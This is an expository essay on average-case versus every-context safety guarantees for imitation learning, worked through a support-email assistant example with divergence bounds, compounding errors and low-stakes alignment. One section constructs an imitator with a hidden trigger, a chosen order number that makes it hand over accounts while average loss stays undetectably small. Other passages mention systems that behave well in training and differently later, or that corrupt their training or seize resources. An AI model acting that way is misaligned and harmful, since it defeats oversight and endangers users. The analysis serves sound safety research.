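# Average-case and every-context guarantees for systems that imitate humans

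## What does it mean for an imitator to be close to a human?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from examples of what a person did in various situations. Training adjusts the system until its own choices resemble the person's, without giving it a score for good or bad outcomes. Engineers have built self-driving cars, robots and game-playing programs this way. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes language model training in the same terms, with human-written text as the demonstrations.

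Imitating a human is appealing for safety because if the person would never do something terrible, a faithful copy wouldn't either. But training makes the copy faithful on average over the situations in its examples, while a safety argument usually needs the copy to be faithful in the particular situation where something terrible is possible.

### A support worker and her imitator

Suppose a software company trains an assistant on 100,000 email replies by one of its support workers. The worker is the *demonstrator*, the human whose choices the system learns to reproduce, and the assistant is the *imitator*. The *context* is everything that either of them sees before replying (the customer's message, the earlier emails in the thread, the account record). The *training distribution*, written P, is how probable each context is in the training data. Password questions are common under P, and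 questions about discontinued products are rare.

The kind of email that matters most comes from an address the company has never seen. The sender claims to have lost access to the old mailbox and asks the company to move the account to the new address. About one email in ten thousand is like this, so the records contain about ten. The worker nearly always asks for proof of identity, but one time in a hundred, when she is tired or rushed, she hands over the account immediately. If the sender is a thief, the thief then has the customer's data.

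In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) use a similar case, a sales rep who emails potential clients, to illustrate that nobody can restart a relationship with a real client after a mistake. In their formalism the context is the whole history so far, which suits email threads well.

### What training minimises

The *log loss* on a recorded reply is minus the natural logarithm (used throughout) of the probability the imitator gave to the reply the worker actually sent. The loss is 0.105 if that probability was 90% and 2.303 if it was 10%. Training makes the average loss as small as it can. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that this procedure is also the basis of language modelling, where the action is the next word and the context is the text before it.

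Write d(a | x) for the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in context x, and m(a | x) for the imitator's probability. The expected log loss at x splits into two parts:

−Σₐ d(a | x) log m(a | x) = Σₐ d(a | x) log [ d(a | x) / m(a | x) ] − Σₐ d(a | x) log d(a | x)

The first sum on the right is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL(d ‖ m), which measures how badly the imitator's probabilities fit the demonstrator's. The remaining term is the demonstrator's entropy, which measures how much her own replies vary in that context and does not depend on the imitator. Training that minimises the log loss averaged over P therefore also minimises KL(d ‖ m) averaged over training contexts, because the two averages differ only by a constant. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) uses this identity to show that the best possible language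 model reproduces the true next-word probabilities in each context. *Scaling Efficient LLMs* (2024) explicitly includes the human in the formula as the source of the true probabilities.

In practice, the constant makes log loss hard to interpret. Suppose the imitator hands over the account in 10% of transfer requests and the worker does so in 1%. The imitator's expected log loss on these requests is 0.127, of which 0.056 comes from the worker's own variability and 0.071 from the gap between the imitator and the worker. Someone who sees only the 0.127 cannot tell how much of it comes from the gap. Separating the two parts requires asking humans, as *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out for language models.

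Training also uses only the records, not the worker's true probabilities. If she asked for proof in all ten recorded transfer requests, an imitator with a 10% handover rate would still have matched all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the records are weak evidence against it.

### Three ways to measure the gap at one context

KL is what training minimises, but *total variation* is easier to turn into a statement about harm. In a given context it is half the sum of the differences in probability:

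TV(x) = ½ Σₐ | d(a | x) − m(a | x) |

The same number is the largest difference between the probabilities that the demonstrator and the imitator give to any one set of actions, which is how *Low Moments, Small Balls and Star Discrepancy* (2026) defines it. It runs from 0 (identical behaviour) to 1 (no action in common). *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that it is also symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. KL has neither property. It also has no upper limit, and is infinite whenever the imitator gives zero probability to something the demonstrator sometimes does.

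Much of the theory uses a third measure, the *squared Hellinger distance*, which compares square roots of probabilities:

H²(x) = Σₐ ( √d(a | x) − √m(a | x) )²

It never exceeds 2, so one impossible action cannot make it infinite, which is why Foster and colleagues prefer it for guarantees about log-loss training. They use the formula above, while Sriraman and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front.

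*Pinsker's inequality* connects what training minimises to total variation:

TV(x) ≤ √( KL(d ‖ m) / 2 )

A small KL forces a small total variation, because the squared Hellinger distance H² is never larger than KL, as *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) proves, and total variation always lies between H²/2 and H. Pinsker's inequality has no general converse. *On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2015) observes that a small total variation does not bound KL without further assumptions, since total variation cannot exceed 1 and KL can be infinite.

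Here are some values for the transfer request, where the only actions are to ask for proof or to hand over the account.

| Worker hands over | Imitator hands over | TV | KL(d ‖ m) | H² | Pinsker's ceiling on TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.101 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.090 | 0.071 | 0.049 | 0.189 |
| 0% | 5% | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.160 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.010 | infinite | 0.010 | none |

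Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact when the probabilities are close to even and loose when one of them is small. The looseness matters because harmful acts are usually improbable. If the worker's rate is 1% and KL is 0.071, Pinsker's inequality guarantees only that the imitator's rate is at most 19.9%. Solving the two-action KL formula directly for the imitator's rate gives a ceiling of 10%. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) recommends this kind of numerical inversion over the simpler inequalities for the same reason.

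In the bottom two rows, an imitator that never makes the worker's occasional mistake has infinite KL, while an imitator that hands over 5% of accounts when the worker would never hand one over has a KL of 0.051. KL(d ‖ m) averages over what the demonstrator does, so it is very sensitive to human actions that the imitator leaves out and much less sensitive to actions that the imitator adds. The opposite would be better for safety. Added actions still raise the KL, because every percentage point of probability that goes to a handover is taken from the right reply.

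### From divergence to harm

Let B be the set of harmful actions in context x. Total variation is the largest gap in probability over any set of actions, and B is one such set, so

m(B | x) ≤ d(B | x) + TV(x)

The imitator's probability of a harmful act exceeds the human's by at most the total variation at that context. If the worker's handover rate is 1% and the total variation is 0.09, the imitator's handover rate is at most 10%, which is its rate in the second row of the table. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) equivalently defines total variation as the largest gap in the expected value of any score between 0 and 1, so the same bound covers graded harm, such as a score that rates a leaked invoice at 0.2 and a stolen account at 1.

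*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) notes that when the worker always does the same thing in a context, total variation is the probability that the imitator does something else.

The inequality compares the imitator with the human, not with a harmless ideal, so the imitator may do any harm that the worker does. The bound can also greatly overstate the added harm. If the worker opens half her emails with "Hi" and the imitator opens all of its emails with "Hello", total variation over full replies is at least 0.5, but nobody is worse off. A small total variation is enough to keep added harm small, but an imitator can be safe without it. One remedy is to sort replies into a few categories, such as "asks for proof" and "hands over", before comparing them. Discarding detail never increases the divergence, and the bound on harm still holds as long as no category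 contains both harmful and harmless replies.

### On average, in most contexts, in every context

Everything so far concerns a single context. A guarantee for the whole system must also specify in which contexts the divergence is small, and there are three common ways to do this.

- On average: the mean of TV(x), with x drawn from P, is at most ε. This is an *average-case guarantee*.
- In most contexts: a context drawn from P has TV(x) above ε with probability at most p.
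- In every context: TV(x) ≤ ε for all x. This is a *uniform guarantee*.

An imitator can have an average divergence of 0.01 because it is off by 0.01 in every context, or because it copies the worker perfectly in 99% of contexts and does something entirely different in the other 1%. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) reports a measured case of this kind from reinforcement learning, with costs in place of divergences. Its safety criterion is a budget on the mean cost per episode. Even the paper's oracle exceeds that budget in a quarter of episodes, because the criterion limits only the mean, not the cost of each episode.

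Unlike the uniform claim, the average-case and most-contexts claims depend on P. This matters once the assistant is deployed, because its emails then come from a *deployment distribution*, written Q, and anyone who can send an email has some influence over Q. A uniform guarantee holds whatever Q is, but the other two carry over only as far as Q resembles P. Theorists measure this with the coverage ratio, the largest factor by which any set of contexts is more likely in deployment than in training. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) point out in *Learning When to Stop* that even infinitely many demonstrations cannot determine what the demonstrator would do in states that the demonstrations never reach.

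Chance in the training data adds another layer, and here the order of the quantifiers decides what a theorem is worth. Compare two statements:

- For every context, with probability 99% over the training run, the imitator is close to the worker there.
- With probability 99% over the training run, the imitator is close to the worker in every context.

The upper statement can be true when the lower one is false. Suppose there are 1,000 contexts and every training run goes wrong in exactly ten of them, a different random ten each time. Any given context then comes out fine in 99% of runs, so the upper statement is true, but the lower one fails in every run. A customer who wrote her email before training began faces a 1% risk, while a thief who can try out the finished assistant before choosing what to send will find one of the ten if he tries long enough. *Certified Safety Curation* computes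 bounds for seventy-five cells of its experiments and states that each holds separately, without claiming that all hold at once.

Proofs of closeness usually assume *realizability*, meaning that the demonstrator's true policy is among those the learner can represent. The assumption fails if, for instance, the worker bases her decisions partly on what she hears over the phone and the assistant sees only the emails.

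The imitator may also be allowed not to act. *Abstention* means that it declines to act and no one acts in its place, as when the policies of Goel and colleagues stop partway through a task. *Deferral* means that it declines and the demonstrator chooses the action, as when the candidate models used by the imitator of Cohen and colleagues disagree about the demonstrator. With either option, a guarantee for every context can be narrowed to cover only the contexts in which the imitator acts by itself. The drawback is greater the more often it abstains or defers.

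### When an average is not enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that an average-case guarantee on the training distribution does not make a powerful system safe, because a catastrophic failure may quickly do irreversible damage. In his view, developers need to know that the system will never fail too badly, even on a new distribution or with small probability. He worried more about failures in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal than about plain blunders. He also thought the difficulty of ensuring good worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with ordinary machine learning might prove impossible.

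His argument depends on mistakes being irreversible, and he later described when an average-case guarantee is enough. In his 2021 post *low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Let ρ be the most damage one decision can do, and k the number of decisions made before developers can retrain the system on the results. The system can then do about ρk of damage before it is retrained. If the support assistant answers 2,000 emails a day, is retrained weekly and can at worst waive a $5 fee, ρk is $70,000, which a large company can absorb. If a single reply can permanently give away a customer's account, ρ is the value of the account, which retraining cannot recover.

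For low-stakes settings, Christiano aims for a total shortfall of order ρk√T over T decisions, so the average shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows. Standard theory proves such a bound only for convex losses, which neural networks do not have, and he calls the extension to neural networks heuristic.

Safety arguments still depend on this distinction. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe when training guarantees mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases. One of the four claims the developer must defend is that the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate. They try to support this claim by confining the agent to an offline data centre that is reset regularly, but they do not think anyone can yet make the whole argument strong.

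Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can recover from any error. Their counterexample is a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash however well it drives afterwards.

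## What does a small average divergence guarantee?

### Few contexts can be far off

Suppose the support assistant's divergence from the worker, averaged over training contexts, is 0.0001. Then at most 0.1% of training contexts can have a divergence of 0.1 or more, because a larger share would push the average above 0.0001. More generally, by *Markov's inequality*, a nonnegative quantity with mean ε reaches a threshold t with probability at most ε/t. Any average-case guarantee therefore implies a most-contexts guarantee at any chosen threshold.

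| Divergence of at least | Largest possible share of training contexts | Emails out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 10 |

The bottom row has room for all ten transfer requests.

The average also limits total added harm. In each context, the imitator's chance of giving a harmful reply exceeds the worker's by at most the total variation distance between them, so over all training contexts its rate of harmful replies exceeds the worker's by at most 0.0001. If the company receives 2,000 emails a day and they resemble the training emails, that is at most one extra harmful reply every five days on average, which many companies would accept.

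It is hard to know that the average is so small, though. Averaging Pinsker's inequality over contexts gives

mean TV ≤ √( mean KL / 2 )

so a developer who wants to guarantee a mean total variation of 0.0001 this way needs a mean KL of 0.00000002. Nobody can read such a number off the training loss, since the worker's own variability contributes far more. The developer needs a theorem that gets from the number of demonstrations to the size of the gap.

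### Errors that lead to more errors

Such a theorem has to account for how the assistant's own replies shape the rest of each thread, because the average above is over contexts that the worker's replies led to. If the assistant misreads a complaint and replies tactlessly, the customer's next message will be of a kind that the worker rarely provoked. The records contain few such messages, so the assistant is more likely to go wrong again.

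*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors can compound in this way so that the total cost grows with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates the result. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the imitator departs from the demonstrator with average probability ε in the demonstrator's own contexts. Then the imitator's expected total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε.

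One factor of T comes from the chance of a mistake, and the other from the loss that can follow it. Until its first mistake, the imitator is in contexts that the demonstrator would also have reached, so its chance of ever making a mistake is at most Tε. After the mistake, the average no longer limits its errors, and each remaining step may add the maximum loss of 1, for a total of at most T. For threads of 20 replies and ε = 0.0001, the chance of any mistake is at most 0.2% and the expected extra loss is at most 0.04. If each mistake added loss only at its own step, the expected extra loss would be at most 0.002.

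The quadratic growth can really happen. Ross and colleagues cite an example from Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before it. During training the program receives the correct previous item, and in use it receives its own previous output. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in use, compared with one mistake when the inputs are correct. (Their own method, DAgger, has the expert label contexts that the learner itself reaches.)

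Still, T²ε is only the worst case for an error rate of ε, and an imitator trained on many demonstrations may do much better. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out that in Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example, a learner can match the expert perfectly after a single demonstration.

### Bounding whole rollouts

Foster and colleagues get a better bound by comparing *rollouts*, which are complete runs of the task, such as a whole email thread. Let n be the number of recorded rollouts, and let |Π| be the size of the *policy class* Π, the set of policies that the learner can represent.

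The argument is simplest when the worker and every policy in Π always do the same thing in a given context. Consider a policy that would depart from the worker's replies somewhere in at least a fraction q of threads. It agrees with all n recorded threads with probability at most (1 − q)ⁿ ≤ e^(−nq), however long the threads are. There are at most |Π| such policies, so the probability that at least one of them agrees with every record is at most |Π|e^(−nq). Setting this bound equal to a small number δ gives q = log(|Π|/δ)/n. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that fits all the records departs from the worker in less than that fraction of threads.

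This also prevents the compounding, so there is no extra factor of T. The threads are identical until the first departure, so the probability of ever departing is the same whether the worker writes the replies, as in the records, or the imitator does, as in deployment. Foster and colleagues consider this symmetry perhaps the most critical step of their proof for such demonstrators.

A real worker varies her replies, so the general argument compares the probabilities of whole threads. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) write the probability of a rollout as the product of the probabilities of the policy's actions and of the environment's responses. The environment's probabilities are the same for every policy, so minimising the log loss means choosing the policy under which the recorded rollouts are most probable.

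Let D² be the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's and the demonstrator's probabilities over whole rollouts. Take a candidate at distance D from the demonstrator, and divide the probability it gives to a recorded rollout by the probability under the demonstrator's true policy. The square root of this ratio averages 1 − D²/2. Over n independent rollouts the average of the product is (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). By Markov's inequality, that is also the most probable it can be that the candidate fits the data as well as the truth does. Adding this up over the policy class, as before, gives Foster and colleagues' guarantee:

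D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n, with probability at least 1 − δ

If log(|Π|/δ) = 1,000 and n = 100 million, then D² is at most 0.00002 and D is at most 0.0045. Total variation never exceeds D, so for any score of a whole thread between 0 and 1, the imitator's average is within 0.0045 of the worker's. This is an excellent guarantee for customer satisfaction or the accuracy of refunds.

Foster and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator always does the same thing in each context, the imitator's average score falls short of the demonstrator's by at most 4D², which is 0.00008 here. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the demonstrator's behavior varies within a context, the shortfall in general shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and they show that no algorithm can always do better.

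The task length T does not appear explicitly in the bound, but it can affect the bound through the policy class. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) studies tasks with a finite set of |S| states and, for deterministic experts, proves a bound of |S|T²/n on the expected loss. Foster and colleagues reconcile this with their own result by noting that log|Π| grows with T if a policy may follow a different rule at every step. A language model uses the same parameters at every step, so log|Π| need not grow with T in this way.

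Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. They trained imitators on rollouts from a simulated walking robot and from the Atari game Beamrider, scaling the rewards so that longer tasks were not worth more. The shortfall did not noticeably grow with task length. On a third task, where the imitator had to close open brackets in the right order, the shortfall did grow with length. They attribute this to the more complex network that longer strings require. The imitator had the same architecture as the expert in all three tasks, so realizability held by design.

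### What the bound takes for granted

The most important assumption for safety is that deployment uses the same environment and the same starting distribution as the demonstrations. D compares two sets of rollouts that may differ only in who is replying. Threads begin in the same way, and the same reply gets the same response from the customer. The theorem no longer applies if the company opens a new product line, because threads will start differently, or if customers write differently once they know they are talking to a machine. It also doesn't cover a thief who picks his opening message after studying the assistant.

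The remaining assumptions are easier to overlook:

- The n demonstrations are complete rollouts, independent of each other. A hundred replies in one long thread count as one demonstration.
- The demonstrator's true policy is in Π.
- The class is finite, and its size is fixed before training. Foster and colleagues extend the bound to infinite classes, with a measure of complexity in place of log|Π|.
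- Training finds the policy in Π with the lowest log loss on the records. Training a neural network comes with no such promise.
- The company deploys that policy unchanged. Additional training or a different way of sampling replies produces a different policy, with a different D.
- The draw of demonstrations was not one of the unlucky ones, which have total probability δ.

Cao and Xie note that log-loss imitation of continuous actions, such as steering angles, cannot work in general when the expert and the environment are both deterministic. They study rounding the actions to a finite set, which works under certain conditions on the environment and the policies but adds its own error.

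The value of 1,000 for log(|Π|/δ) is also optimistically low. A network with a million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, can represent up to 2^16,000,000 policies, so log|Π| is about 11 million. With 100 million demonstrations, the bound on D² is 0.22, so D may be as large as 0.47. Large networks often imitate much better than this, but we can't explain why by counting policies.

### A floor under rare harms

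Now consider a harm that the demonstrator almost never does. Let p be the probability that one of her rollouts contains the harm, and q the same probability for the imitator. Sorting rollouts into harmful and harmless cannot increase the Hellinger distance, so (√q − √p)² ≤ D², and therefore

q ≤ (√p + D)²

Foster and colleagues use a similar inequality in their proofs. It bounds one policy's expected harm by a small multiple of the other's plus a term proportional to D².

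If p is 10⁻⁹, one harmful rollout in a billion, and the class and data are the same as before, then √p is 0.00003 and D is 0.0045, so q can be as high as 0.00002. This limit is much tighter than the total variation bound, p + D, which would allow 0.0045, but it is still about 20,000 times the human's rate.

The next table gives the bound on q for other values, with log(|Π|/δ) still at 1,000.

| Human's rate p | n = 10⁶ | n = 10⁸ | n = 10¹⁰ | n = 10¹² |
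|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.1 × 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻² |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0 | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

The guarantee is good for common harms. With 100 million demonstrations, an imitator of someone who does the harm once in a hundred rollouts does it at most 1.1 times in a hundred. For rare harms, the bound hardly depends on the human. In the column for 100 million demonstrations, replacing a person who does the harm once in a billion rollouts with one who never does it lowers the bound by only about 1%. The bound for a person who never does the harm is D², which depends only on the size of the policy class, the chosen δ and the number of demonstrations.

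We cannot tell from the records whether a person is perfectly careful or only very careful. Suppose one candidate policy never hands over an account without proof, and another does so in one thread out of n. If the second policy were the true one, n recorded threads would still contain no such handover with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% for large n. So even if the real worker never makes such a handover, her n threads cannot rule out the second policy.

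No training method removes this limit in general. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with only two candidate policies in which every algorithm has an expected shortfall of at least a constant times T/n, where each of the T steps is worth up to 1. The bound holds even if the learner can ask the demonstrator what she would do in the situations it reaches during training.

A large policy class can also raise the lowest probability of harm that a learner can achieve. For example, there might be 1,400 rare kinds of thread, each with probability 1/n and two possible responses, one right and one harmful. The worker always responds correctly. There are 2^1,400 policies, so log|Π| is about 970. Each kind of thread is missing from the records with probability 37%, and a learner with no other clue then guesses wrong half the time. Its expected probability of harm is about 260/n, compared with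 zero for the worker. The theorem's ceiling for a class of this size is about 2,000/n, which is less than ten times the learner's expected probability of harm.

Multiplying the floor by the number of rollouts gives the total number of harmful rollouts the bound allows. If deployment lasts as long as the training record, with another n rollouts, that total is about 2 log(|Π|/δ), which is 2,000 in the running example whether n is a million or a trillion. More data makes each rollout safer, but a company that deploys its assistant in proportion to its data gets no improvement in the guaranteed total.

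Lowering the ceiling for the one-in-a-billion harm to four times the human's rate requires D² to be no larger than p, which takes two trillion demonstrations.

The support company has 100,000 records. If we treat each as a separate short thread and keep log(|Π|/δ) at 1,000, the bound on how often the assistant gives away an account is 2% of emails. Transfer requests are 0.01% of emails, and the worker gives away an account in 1% of them, so her overall rate is one in a million. An assistant that gave away the account in every transfer request would have an overall rate of 0.01%, which is still within the bound.

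The assistant won't necessarily do so. It may have learned from thousands of other emails that the worker checks identities before changing anything, and apply the same habit to transfer requests. The ceiling is what can be proved from the number of demonstrations. A better guarantee has to come from knowledge of how the network generalises, which the proof doesn't use.

### When no candidate matches the human

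So far we have assumed that the demonstrator's policy is in the class. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where it isn't, either because the model is too small or because the human acts on information the model lacks, such as the support worker's phone calls.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that log-loss training can then select a policy that is further from the demonstrator than the best one available, by a factor that grows with the task's length, T. In their construction, the best candidate has a squared Hellinger distance of at most ε² from the demonstrator, but training selects one whose squared distance is of order ε²T, up to a constant limit.

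A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose every reply is 1,000 words long and the learner has two candidates:

- Candidate A copies the worker perfectly except in one thread out of 10,000, where it gives each of her words only a twentieth of the right probability.
- Candidate B is very slightly wrong about every word in every thread, with a KL of 0.00025 per word.

In its one bad thread, A has an excess loss of log 20, or about 3, on each of 1,000 words. This averages 0.30 over all threads, compared with 0.25 for B, so training picks B. But A's D² over whole threads is 0.0002, while B's is about 0.12. The log loss adds a penalty for every word of the thread that A gets completely wrong, whereas D² counts that thread only once.

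For log-loss training, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a bound that multiplies the best candidate's D² by a factor of order T log W, where W is the largest ratio of the demonstrator's probability for an action to any candidate's. If some candidate gives zero probability to something the demonstrator does, W is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The factor also contains 1/δ, which they remove by training several imitators on separate parts of the data and choosing among them with a more robust method.

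That more robust method, the *ρ-estimator*, replaces the logarithm with a bounded function, so that no single rollout can dominate the loss. Its error is within a constant factor of the best candidate's, whatever the length of the task. But it must compare every candidate with every other, which is impractical for large classes. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that every method that sums a separate loss for each step has a factor of order T in some cases. In the cases they construct for this proof, though, even the best candidate's error is exponentially small. For a simple family of language models they show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant as T grows.

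With an imperfect class, more data no longer lowers the bound to zero, which is a problem for rare harms. Suppose the best candidate has a D² of one in a million and the task has 1,000 steps. The bound for log-loss training then contains a term of order one in a thousand, even before multiplying by log W, and this term does not shrink as the company collects more demonstrations. If the human does the harm once in a billion rollouts, the term is a million times her rate. The ρ-estimator would reduce it to around a thousand times her rate.

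I therefore think realizability is the assumption a developer should worry about most, after the assumption of a shared environment. Nobody has an exact description of a human's policy to check it against.

### When total loss is what matters

An average bound is enough if each error does little harm and training continues. For the assistant that can at worst waive a $5 fee, an average divergence of 0.0001 over 2,000 emails a day costs the company at most $1 a day in expectation.

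In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano adds up losses in a similar way. He splits the total shortfall into one term per decision, and each term is the difference that decision makes if the system behaves well from then on. In a low-stakes setting no term can be large, so no single context can dominate the sum. Developers also don't have to anticipate difficult contexts, because they retrain on the ones that arise.

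He says the argument requires that the AI be unable to corrupt its own training or seize resources quickly, since either would let a few decisions do lasting damage. The argument also assumes a perfect objective, and he admits that the real consequences of some decisions take years to show. Similarly, an imitator needs the worker to keep answering some of the new emails herself, so that it has new examples to imitate. He thinks a world of low-stakes decisions could still go badly wrong if it deteriorated in thousands of small steps that people could not understand. He sets catastrophes aside as a separate problem, which he does not quite know how to formulate.

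Buhl and colleagues try to apply the low-stakes idea. Their research agent learns through *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge, or a simulation of one, decides who is right. They rely on continued training during deployment to keep the error rate from rising much above its level at the end of initial training.

Since they cannot tell which errors will remain, they assume the worst, that the agent errs exactly where the judges fail to notice and that its errors form a coordinated plan. The developer then has to ask how many bad actions it takes to cause a disaster. If the agent takes 10,000 actions between resets of its data centre and errs in one out of a thousand, it makes about ten errors between resets. The developer must therefore argue that ten errors, or somewhat more in an unlucky run, cannot cause a disaster. The support company could not make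 this argument, because one bad reply is enough for an account to be stolen.

Nobody knows how to obtain robust evidence that a system isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward, which Buhl and colleagues call a major gap in their sketch. They also expect getting good human judgements to be one of the hardest parts. In a high-stakes setting, where retraining comes too late, the developer would instead need a guarantee that the system won't behave well in training and then behave differently later. They consider this much harder to defend.

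*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally. It argues that safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while AI safety cases mostly justify a finished system at deployment. This seems especially relevant to any claim that a setting is low-stakes, because whether a single error does little harm depends on the permissions, backups and human checks around the system, and companies often change these. For example, the fee-waiving assistant's setting stops being low-stakes once someone gives it permission to change the email address on an account.

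## How can harm concentrate in rare or chosen contexts?

### An assistant with one bad order number

Suppose every email to the support company quotes an eight-digit order number, and all 100 million numbers are equally likely. The emails that quote one particular number, say 20418833, have a total probability of 10⁻⁸ under the training distribution. Call this set of contexts Z.

Now imagine an imitator that copies the worker perfectly outside Z. Inside Z, it keeps only a thousandth of each of her probabilities and puts the rest on handing over the account. If h is the handover, then for emails in Z

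m(a | x) = d(a | x) / 1,000 for every action a other than h

m(h | x) = d(h | x) / 1,000 + 0.999

The extra log loss is large when an email from Z arrives and the worker asks for proof. The imitator gave that reply only a thousandth of the right probability, so its extra loss is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). But only one email in 100 million is from Z, so the average extra loss is about 7 × 10⁻⁸ nats. The average total variation is about 10⁻⁸, ten thousand times smaller than the 0.0001 that seemed acceptable for everyday business.

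Training will probably not reveal the problem. Ten million emails contain at least one from Z with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^10,000,000, or about 10%. If they contain none, the imitator and the worker's true policy assign the same probability to each recorded reply, so their log losses are equal. Detecting the problem by measuring the average loss on new emails is impractical. If the loss on a single reply has a standard deviation of 1 nat, reducing the standard error of the average to 7 × 10⁻⁸ takes about 200 trillion emails. The guarantee of Foster and colleagues, with log(|Π|/δ) at 1,000 and each email counted as a separate rollout, rules out this imitator only after about 100 billion demonstrations.

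At 2,000 emails a day, an email from Z arrives by chance about once every 137 years. But a thief who knows the number can quote it today, and the assistant will hand over the account with probability 99.9%. The next table varies the probability of Z, and the thief's success rate is the same in every row.

| Probability of Z | Average extra loss (nats) | Chance that 10 million emails include one | Average wait at 2,000 emails a day |
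|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | nearly 100% | 5 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | nearly 100% | 1.4 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 63% | 14 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 10% | 137 years |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1% | 13,700 years |

Making the harm more reliable also adds little to the loss. If an imitator keeps only a millionth of the worker's probabilities in Z, its extra loss doubles and the thief's success rate rises to 99.9999%.

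The construction proves that an imitator can have a small average divergence and still be almost certain to cause harm in a context that someone can choose. It doesn't show that training would ever produce such an imitator. The thief also has to find the number, which takes about 50 million emails on average if he tries numbers one by one, though he can reuse it once he has found it. How worried we should be depends on how a real network behaves in contexts its training data don't cover, and on whether someone has tampered with the data.

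### Contexts missing from the records

*Missing mass* is the total probability of everything that doesn't appear in a sample. If 5% of future emails will be of kinds not found in the company's records, the missing mass is 5%.

Alan Turing devised a simple way to estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of the kinds of item that the records leave out, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The *Good–Turing estimate* is the number of items that occur exactly once, divided by the size of the sample. If 5,000 of the 100,000 recorded emails are each the only one of their kind, the estimate is 5%.

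The estimate works because the share of emails that are the only one of their kind in the records is also the share that would have been new if each had arrived last. Formally, a kind of email with probability p contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected missing mass and p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected estimate. Added up over all kinds, the two differ by at most 1/n.

The missing mass is also rarely far from its expected value. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a bound of e^(−ε²n) on the probability that it exceeds this value by ε or more. For n = 100,000 emails, the probability that it exceeds this value by one percentage point or more is at most one in 22,000.

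The estimate has two weaknesses in a safety argument. First, it depends on how the company sorts its emails. Almost no two emails have identical text, so without sorting the missing mass is close to 100%. Sorting by product and type of request gives a more useful number, but only if the imitator treats all emails of one kind alike. The imitator with the bad order number doesn't, and its bad emails belong to kinds that the records cover well. Second, the estimate is far too coarse for tiny sets such as Z, because a margin of one percentage point is a million times the probability of Z.

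*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* considers a simple case in which the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, and the learner copies that action in every state that appears in the demonstrations. The learner can therefore make mistakes only in states missing from the demonstrations. The probability that the demonstrator is in such a state at a given step is called the missing mass. With |S| states and n demonstrations, its expected value is at most 4|S|/(9n), or 0.44% for 1,000 states and 100,000 demonstrations.

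The worst case for the learner is a large number of states with probability 1/(n + 1) each, much like the 1,400 rare kinds of thread in the previous section. The problem remains even if the learner knows exactly how the environment responds to every action. The paper proves this with an environment in which each rollout stays in its starting state. If that state is missing from the records, the learner knows what each action will lead to but has no information about which one the demonstrator would take.

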